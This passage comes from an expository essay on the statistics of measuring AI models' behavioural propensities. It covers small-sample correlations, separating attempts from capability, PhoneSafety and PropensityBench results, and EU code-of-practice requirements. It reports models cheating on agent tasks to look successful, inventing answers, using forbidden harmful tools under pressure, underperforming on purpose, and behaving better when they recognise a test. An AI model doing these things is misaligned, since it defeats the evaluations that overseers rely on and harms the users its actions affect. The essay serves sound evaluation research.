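Wang and colleagues report that a small sample misled them. Among their first seven models, those that were better at recognising harmless records of agents' actions seemed worse at avoiding harmful tasks themselves (a rank correlation of −0.64). That estimate was compatible with any correlation from about −0.94 to 0.22, by the formula above. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Leaving out one developer's models changed the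 18-model correlation to between −0.22 and 0.39, depending on the developer.

Their strongest result was more robust. After adjustment for ability, models that did less of the work in harmful agent tasks also tended to resist prompts designed to bypass their training (partial correlation 0.72, 19 models). The standard formula gives a confidence interval of about 0.38 to 0.89. When the researchers resampled whole developers instead of single models, the interval widened to 0.17 to 0.97. Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so some agreement was to be expected. For other relations, they calculate that their study had an 80% chance of detecting a partial correlation of about 0.62. The dispositions that psychologists found in people had partial correlations nearer 0.2.

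### Cheating and invented answers

A study from August 2026 shows how these problems combine. The researchers tested 20 models to find out whether a model that bluffs in conversation will also cheat when it works as an agent. Two tests measured how often a model broke the rules of an agent task to appear successful. Two others measured overconfidence, one of them by asking about something that does not exist and counting how often the model made up a plausible answer.

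Models that invented more answers also tended to cheat more on one of the agent tasks. The researchers report this correlation as highly significant, which conventionally means at the 0.1% level. With 20 models, that requires a rank correlation of nearly 0.7. But the correlation came mostly from the models at the extremes and disappeared among those in the middle. Every model that invented answers at a high rate also cheated at a high rate, but the reverse did not seem to hold.

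One explanation is a general propensity to bluff. The researchers also offer a more mundane one, that developers have different priorities. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's models clustered at the high end of both measures, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was at the low end of both. Anthropic may have trained against both faults while the others gave them less attention.

Invented figures show how strong this effect could be. Here, three developers have three models each.

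| Developer | Cheating rates | Invention rates |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10%, 20%, 30% | 25%, 10%, 25% |
| B | 40%, 50%, 60% | 55%, 40%, 55% |
| C | 70%, 80%, 90% | 85%, 70%, 85% |

Across all nine models, the two rates correlate at 0.91. Within each developer, the correlation is exactly zero, so knowing that one of A's models invents more than A's other models wouldn't help predict whether it cheats more. Subtracting each developer's average before calculating the correlation would reveal this, but with 20 models from a few developers, it would leave little to analyse.

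The data favour neither explanation clearly. The researchers' other test of overconfidence, which they consider cleaner, had only a moderate and statistically uncertain relation to cheating, and they count this against a general propensity. The correlation also does not control for ability, and a model may invent an answer because it can't tell that the thing in question does not exist. The cause may not matter much to a forecaster who only wants to know which of these models to distrust. But it matters for a model from a new developer, because only a shared propensity would carry over to it, not one company's priorities.

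They also looked for a link between cheating and how hard a model tries to work out the purpose of a test. The correlations were 0.17 and −0.15, neither significant. With only 20 models, a measured correlation of 0.17 is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.29 to 0.57, so a moderate link could still exist.

### Designs that do better

Adding models would help, but there may never be 400 independent ones. Evaluators can learn more from the models they have by changing how they compare them.

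| Design | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One model under different settings | Differences in developer, training and stored knowledge | Whether the setting also changes how hard the task is, and whether other models respond alike |
| Pairs of models matched on ability | Measured ability as the explanation | Abilities nobody measured, and other differences in training |
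| Checkpoints from one training run | Differences in developer and architecture | Whether skill and habit changed together |
| Several traits, each measured by several methods | A score that belongs to one test format | Whether the trait predicts anything that ability does not |

The type-error experiment used the first design, which can also separate two propensities. On larger jobs the model gave up sooner, but its cheating rate did not detectably rise. In the August bluffing study, DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated on one task more than ten times as often when only complete success earned credit as when partial success also counted.

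Running one model under ten prompts still gives a sample of one model, however. Jo and Wilson argue that wording, sampling settings and context shift a model's scores systematically, so the shifts may not cancel out as random errors do. An evaluator should change one setting at a time and keep everything else fixed, including the harness. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) found that the harness accounted for 14% of the variance in coding agents' ability. Many runs can then establish how one model responds, but the evaluator has to repeat the experiment on enough other models to learn whether models in general respond that way.

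Matching works best when the models are close in both ability and origin. In the data from Wang and colleagues, Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3, both 70-billion-parameter models from Meta, scored 47% and 50% on a test of graduate-level science, but their safety scores on harmful agent tasks were 0.78 and 0.39. Neither the developer nor this measure of ability explains a gap that large.

The science test may still miss the ability that affects the safety score, which counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. The highest safety score, 0.89, went to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, one of the weakest models in the study. Llama 3.3 may be more willing to do harmful tasks than Llama 3.1, or it may just be better at using tools. An evaluator could distinguish these explanations by matching models on harmless versions of the same tasks. Noise in the matching score is a problem, as it is in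 a regression, because two models with equal scores can differ in true ability.

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. Comparing checkpoints shows whether a habit changes when ability does not. Most published comparisons are coarser. Ren and colleagues compared chat models with base models, which have not yet had the training that turns them into assistants, and found that calibration error was 11.5% higher on average in the chat models. Comparing a developer's successive releases is another rough substitute. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested whether models can predict which tasks they will succeed at. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, but Claude models showed an upward trend that pooling all the models would have hidden.

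Training tends to improve everything at once, which is a weakness of comparing checkpoints. If skill and checking both rise steadily, they will correlate almost perfectly across fifty checkpoints, and neighbouring checkpoints are too similar to count as separate cases. Branching solves much of this. An evaluator trains some copies of one checkpoint on a habit and others on a skill, then compares them. Chen and colleagues did this when they rewarded some copies of a model for solving problems and others for judging solutions. Any difference between the copies must then come from the training, which may still have changed both skill and habit.

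The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed the last design in 1959. Suppose an evaluator measures persistence, checking and ability in many models, once with coding tasks and once with research tasks. The two persistence scores should correlate clearly above zero. They should also correlate more strongly with each other than persistence on coding tasks does with checking on research tasks, where both the trait and the method differ. The hardest requirement is that they correlate more strongly than persistence and ability do when both are measured on coding tasks. If the two persistence scores correlate at 0.6 but persistence and ability on coding tasks correlate at 0.7, the persistence score mostly reflects how well a model does at coding.

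*Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) applied these criteria to language models playing 75 assigned personalities. The researchers measured six traits by three methods and made 360 comparisons. Scores for the same trait agreed across methods in 99% of comparisons, but only 68% passed all three criteria. Intellectual curiosity, the trait nearest to a thinking disposition, was among the weakest. Since the personalities came from the prompt, the study shows that tests can recover an imposed trait, but not that models have stable traits of their own.

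The methods also have to be genuinely different. Contreras also compared the new questionnaire scales with an older personality questionnaire, but the way a model answers questionnaires can affect its scores on both. Two behavioural tests can disagree sharply even when they target the same behaviour. In *ImpossibleBench* (2025), GPT-5 cheated on 76% of tasks in one set of programming problems and 2.9% in another, so an evaluator who used only one set would have called it a habitual cheat or honest depending on the set. Models might still rank in the same order on both sets, but confirming that requires a sample large enough to distinguish a correlation of 0.6 from one of 0.7, and 17 models is far too few.

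## What evaluations of model behaviour can conclude

A safety test that counts failed attempts at a harmful task as safe will flatter weak models, which may explain the high safety score of Llama 3.1's 8-billion-parameter version. Evaluators can find out by splitting the rate they observe into two parts:

rate of unwanted outcomes = chance of attempting × chance that an attempt succeeds

The first part is mainly a propensity and the second mainly a capability. Suppose two models each produce an unwanted outcome in 10 of 500 runs, or 2%.

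| | Reluctant model | Clumsy model |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with an attempt | 4% | 20% |
| Attempts that succeed | 50% | 10% |
| Unwanted outcomes | 2% | 2% |
| Unwanted outcomes if 90% of attempts succeeded | 3.6% | 18% |

If later versions attempt as often as before but succeed in 90% of their attempts, the reluctant model's rate nearly doubles from 2%, while the clumsy model's rises ninefold to 18%. An evaluator who knew only the original 2% rate could not predict this difference.

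The attempt rate may also change. Under the stopping rule for persistence, an agent that expects to succeed has more reason to try, so attempts could rise with ability, though new safety training could reduce them. A low rate of unwanted outcomes in a weak model is therefore poor evidence of how its successor will behave, and even a well-measured attempt rate has to be measured again in the successor.

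Scoring attempts also yields more data. In 500 runs, the 95% interval for unwanted outcomes is about 1% to 4% for both models. For attempts, it is 3% to 6% for the reluctant model and 17% to 24% for the clumsy one. If 100 runs produce no unwanted outcomes, the true rate could still be 3%, and a model that succeeds in a tenth of its attempts could be making them in 30% of runs.

Evaluators have to define an attempt before they see the results. If they count only a completed first step as an attempt, a model that isn't capable enough to complete that step will again look safe.

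### Phone agents that fail to act

*Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar split to agents that operate smartphones. Its benchmark, PhoneSafety, has 700 moments from real phone interactions at which the next action matters for safety. In one, the user has asked for a song and the app requires a paid subscription. Asking the user first is safe, and tapping the subscribe button is unsafe. Tapping somewhere irrelevant counts as failing to do anything useful, even though it costs the user nothing.

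The unsafe rate is then the chance of taking any relevant action multiplied by the chance that such an action is unsafe. The table shows four of the eight models, scored on the 684 moments that a program could grade.

| | Success on ordinary phone tasks | Relevant actions | Unsafe share of relevant actions | Unsafe actions overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.9% | 72.4% | 14.3% | 10.4% |
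| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.0% | 65.8% | 12.0% | 7.9% |
| MobileAgent 3.5 | 52.8% | 50.7% | 68.6% | 34.8% |
| AutoGLM 9B | 26.7% | 28.5% | 33.3% | 9.5% |

AutoGLM and Gemini took unsafe actions about equally often, but AutoGLM did nothing useful in 71.5% of cases. If AutoGLM acted as often as Gemini and a third of its actions were still unsafe, its unsafe rate would be about 24%. Claude Opus 4.6 and MobileAgent 3.5 are nearly matched on ability, since they scored almost the same on ordinary tasks, though the rule for Claude's clicks was more lenient. Their unsafe shares differ by a factor of nearly six.

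Tang and colleagues provide further evidence that models can be harmless because they lack ability. When they removed the screenshots from 200 cases, the average rate of doing nothing useful rose from 35% to 77%, and unsafe actions fell from 13% to 4%. Counting only harmful actions would make the models look safer without the screenshots.

Across the eight models, success on ordinary tasks correlated at 0.91 with taking a relevant action and at only 0.24 with choosing safely among relevant actions. Tang and colleagues conclude that general ability does not reliably predict safe choices. With only eight models, though, a measured correlation of 0.24 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.56 to 0.81.

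An agent's failure to act can also reflect its instructions as well as a lack of ability. When the researchers replaced the cautious instructions with ones that let agents proceed on the user's existing authority, Gemini's rate of doing nothing useful rose from 30% to 46.5%. Its ability had not changed, so the instructions must have affected the rate.

The unsafe share also depends on the kind of decision. At 102 moments where both choices were taps on clearly separate parts of the screen, 20% of MobileAgent's relevant actions were unsafe, against 69% overall. It did far worse when the user's request was harmful and the right response was to stop. The scoring contributes to this, because in most such cases any readable action that continued the task counted as unsafe, whether or not it would have worked.

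### Making the harmful option easy

Another way to separate propensity from capability is to make success almost automatic, so that only the model's choice varies. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) does this by giving agents two simulated tools for the same job, one safe and one harmful. The instructions forbid using the harmful tool and explain the damage it would do. The harmful tool needs no inputs, so even a weak model can call it.

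The safe tool always returns an error, and the agent learns that the error isn't its fault. It can keep trying, give up or use the forbidden tool. If it doesn't use the forbidden tool, it receives up to 12 messages that increase the pressure to finish. The messages in each task use one of six kinds of pressure, such as a deadline, a financial loss or a hint that nobody is checking. The benchmark combines 979 scenarios with each kind of pressure to make 5,874 tasks, covering cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and self-proliferation, which includes an agent copying itself or acquiring resources.

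The score is the share of tasks in which the agent ever uses the forbidden tool. The table shows five of the 12 models and the average for all 12.

| | Before any pressure | After all the pressure messages | The same, with a harmless-sounding tool name |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
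| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Average of 12 models | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

Before any pressure, Gemini 2.0 Flash looked about as safe as o3. After the messages pressuring it, it used the forbidden tool more than seven times as often. Testing under only one set of conditions would not have shown this.

Sehwag and colleagues attribute the increase to pressure, but some of it may come from repetition. The agent has 13 stages in which to use the tool, one before any pressure and one after each of 12 pressure messages. GPT-4o used it in 4.7% of tasks at the first stage. If the chance had stayed at 4.7% at every stage, GPT-4o would have used the tool in 1 − 0.953^13, or about 47%, of tasks, close to the measured 46.1%. The same calculation for Gemini 2.0 Flash gives 39%, half the measured rate, so pressure or repeated failure probably affected that model. Over 90% of GPT-4o's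 uses came immediately after a pressure message, which suggests that the messages prompted them, but a neutral reminder might have had the same effect. Control runs with 12 neutral messages would show how much the pressure adds.

When asked, the models said in more than 99% of cases that the forbidden tool was not allowed, so ignorance of the rule can't explain most of their use of the tool. This gap between answers and actions also supports the argument in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) that a model's replies to described scenarios do not show how it will behave as an agent in deployment.

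The effect of renaming the tool is harder to classify. The warnings stayed the same, but a model now had to connect them to a tool with a harmless name. Sehwag and colleagues see the increase as evidence that the models react to alarming words more than to consequences. Recognising a danger without such words is partly a skill, so propensity may not fully explain the increase.

The paper also reports that models' propensity to use the forbidden tool is "largely decoupled" from their general capability, with a correlation of about 0.10. The direction of the correlation is unclear, because the graph's caption links higher capability to more use of the forbidden tool, while the text links it to more safety. With only 12 models, the direction hardly matters, since a correlation of 0.10 is compatible with true values from about −0.50 to 0.64. The paper also measures capability with a leaderboard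 based on people's preferences between chatbot answers, which is very different from measuring the ability to use these tools.

### Varying incentives and extrapolating

Evaluators usually look for unwanted behaviour by red-teaming, which means searching for prompts that make a model misbehave. A successful search shows that the behaviour is possible, but not how often it would occur or how close the model is to behaving that way under ordinary conditions. Voudouris and colleagues would instead vary the incentives in graded steps and run the model many times at each level.

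PropensityBench comes close to this because it applies pressure in graded levels. However, each message combines five components of pressure, such as the deadline and the consequences of delay, and later messages come from more senior people. The results therefore can't show which component matters.

Some behaviours are too dangerous to test directly. For these, Voudouris and colleagues suggest varying the same incentives in harmless tasks with a similar structure, then extrapolating. They compare this to how engineers estimate a material's strength without breaking it. For example, an evaluator could offer increasingly large rewards for bypassing a trivial rule and use the results to estimate what a model would do when breaking the rule would be dangerous.

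The extrapolation depends on the curve's shape. The table shows two invented curves for how often a model breaks a rule as the incentive increases. Curve A keeps rising towards 100%, and curve B levels off at 20%.

| Level of incentive | Curve A | Curve B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 4% | 4% |
| 3 | 8% | 7% |
| 8 | 73% | 19% |

An evaluator who tested levels 0 to 3 with a few hundred runs each could not tell the curves apart, yet they differ greatly at level 8. Engineers can choose between such curves because they have a theory of how materials deform, but as Voudouris and colleagues acknowledge, nobody has a comparable theory of how language models respond to incentives. For some propensities, the curve may also fall after rising, as in the two-sided model.

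The method also assumes that an incentive works similarly in harmless and dangerous tasks. Voudouris and colleagues call finding such shared features the main scientific challenge. PropensityBench gives some reason to doubt the assumption. Under the same kinds of pressure, o4-mini used the forbidden tool in 31% of cybersecurity tasks but 4% of biology tasks. Safety training may cover some topics more thoroughly than others. If so, behaviour in harmless tasks, which safety training has no reason to cover, could be an especially poor guide to behaviour in dangerous ones.

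### The case for measuring behaviour

As models become more capable, more of their attempts at unwanted actions succeed, so the rate of unwanted outcomes approaches the rate of attempts. Most of the remaining risk then depends on a model's propensity to make the attempt. Sehwag and colleagues add that a model can gain a dangerous capability quickly through new tools or further training, so an audit of its current capabilities may soon be out of date.

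Another argument for publishing measures of behaviour is economic. Developers already have commercial reasons to measure capability, and detailed capability tests can help them build stronger models. They have less reason to publish how often their models flatter users or break rules. Behaviour can also improve or worsen from one release to the next, depending on how the developer trains the model, so publishing a measure of behaviour could affect it more than publishing another capability score would affect capability.

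Developers can report more on a model's capabilities than on its propensities. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares a code-writing model with other models on three tests of biological knowledge. Its section on propensities reports only one assessment, which tests whether the model gives answers that contradict its own knowledge. The report describes this assessment as an initial step.

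The scenarios can be criticised as unrealistic, because few workplaces have a safe tool that always fails alongside a forbidden one that always works. Sehwag and colleagues accept that tests with real tools would be more realistic. An artificial scenario can still show that an incentive changes a model's behaviour, but not how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use, which also depends on how often such situations arise. If a model breaks a rule in 40% of high-pressure tasks and 1% of others, it breaks the rule in 1.4% of all tasks when 1% of them are high-pressure and in 8.8% when 20% are.

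Dependence on context is a more serious problem when evaluators describe a model as generally honest or cautious. MobileAgent's unsafe share and o4-mini's results both varied several-fold within a single benchmark, and a coding model started far more repairs when it could earn partial credit. A model can still have a stable propensity if this variation follows a known pattern, such as a steady rise with the incentive. If nobody can predict the variation, the evaluator has measured little beyond behaviour in those scenarios. A correlation between two behaviours does not establish a general trait either, since it may reflect developers' priorities.

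A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Suppose it recognises 60% of test scenarios and never misbehaves in those. If it misbehaves in 2% of all the scenarios, it misbehaves in 5% of the ones it believes are real. Recognition can also raise the observed rate, because the model may treat a forbidden action as part of a game. Evaluators can look for signs of recognition in the model's reasoning and compare runs with and without them, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

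Tests may also be too short to reveal unwanted actions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a more persistent model also took more unwanted actions, which existing evaluations had missed. Length alone can raise the risk. If each step has a 0.1% chance of an unwanted action, about 5% of 50-step runs will contain at least one, compared with 63% of 1,000-step runs.

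### The European code of practice

The European Union's July 2025 code for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the signatories. The code's part on safety and security applies only to providers of the most advanced models.

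The *Safety & Security Chapter*, in the Future of Life Institute's web copy, defines propensities as "inclinations or tendencies of a model to exhibit some behaviours or patterns". It lists ten, including discriminatory bias, lawlessness, resistance to changes in the model's goals and collusion with other AI systems. The list is not meant to be complete, and it omits persistence and checking. One of the ten is "lack of performance reliability", which may come from low ability as easily as from careless habits.

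Signatories must evaluate a model's capabilities, propensities and effects, and what its circumstances allow it to do. They must also describe its propensities in a report to the EU's AI Office before release, and monitor them afterwards.

Propensities matter less when companies decide whether a risk is acceptable. Signatories generally do this by setting risk tiers, which they must define by capabilities and "may additionally" define by propensities. A company can therefore follow the code without limiting how often its model attempts something harmful. Defining tiers by capability is cautious in one respect, because a dangerous capability counts even if the model has never shown an inclination to use it. But a tier based only on capability would rank the reluctant model as more dangerous than the clumsy one because a larger share of its attempts succeed, regardless of how rarely it tries.

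The code also asks evaluators to bring out the "full range" of a model's capabilities and propensities. For a capability, this means finding the best performance the model can reach. For a propensity, it is informative to know both the model's usual behaviour and the most extreme behaviour anyone can provoke, and evaluators have to state which one they are reporting.

Its standards for evidence are more demanding. Evaluations should have large enough samples, control for confounding variables and be repeated under different conditions. To show that results apply outside the test, a company can document how the test environment differs from real use. An evaluator who followed these standards would have to consider ability as a confounding variable, even though the definition of propensities doesn't mention it.

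### What a report should state

A reader needs to know how well the system does the same task when doing it is acceptable. A general benchmark is a weak substitute, because a model can be good at mathematics and bad at operating a phone. *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?* (2026) measures ability separately for each kind of misbehaviour it tests. For distorting information, the measure is how often the model completes the comparison version of the task faithfully. For deliberate underperformance, it is the model's accuracy without the instruction that prompts it to underperform. For taking a risky route after the normal tool fails, it is only how often the model calls the normal tool at least once. This is a weak test of ability, but a model that never calls the normal tool never sees it fail, so it has not faced the choice of whether to take the risky route.

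The report should also describe what the system stood to gain, what it had been told about the rules, and whether anything suggested that someone was watching. Results at several levels of an incentive are more useful than one average. A neutral condition of the same length shows the effect of repetition alone.

The report should describe the harness because it is part of the system. Voudouris and colleagues point out that a fragile glass remains fragile inside a protective box. Similarly, filters and approval steps can make unwanted outcomes less frequent without changing how often the model attempts them, and another company may use the model without those protections. The report should also give the effort setting and the limits on time and steps. More reasoning can improve a model's judgement, but it can also make its attempts at unwanted outcomes more successful, and a longer run gives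 it more chances to attempt them.

Evaluation results have several sources of uncertainty, but reports often include only one. The margins in PropensityBench, such as 10.5% ± 0.6 for o3, come from repeating the evaluation three times. They do not include uncertainty from the choice of scenarios, even though o3's rate ranged from 7% in biology to 15% in cybersecurity. Grading also adds error. Two experts who labelled the same 158 phone actions agreed on 86% of them. Resampling whole scenarios and reporting the graders' agreement would show more of this uncertainty.

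An entry for the clumsy model might look like this, with invented figures. Each row covers 500 runs, and the ranges are 95% intervals that treat the runs as independent.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Model version, harness, tools and full instructions |
| Effort | High reasoning setting, at most 200 steps |
| Success on a harmless version of the task | 12% (9% to 15%) |
| Attempts under ordinary instructions | 5% (3% to 7%) |
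| Attempts when only complete success earns credit | 20% (17% to 24%) |
| Unwanted outcomes when only complete success earns credit | 2% (1% to 4%) |

Suppose the next version completes the harmless task 90% of the time. If its attempts at the harmful task also succeeded 90% of the time and its attempt rates stayed the same, unwanted outcomes would rise to about 4.5% under ordinary instructions and 18% when only complete success earns credit. The developer could check the attempt rates before release, without waiting for the outcomes.
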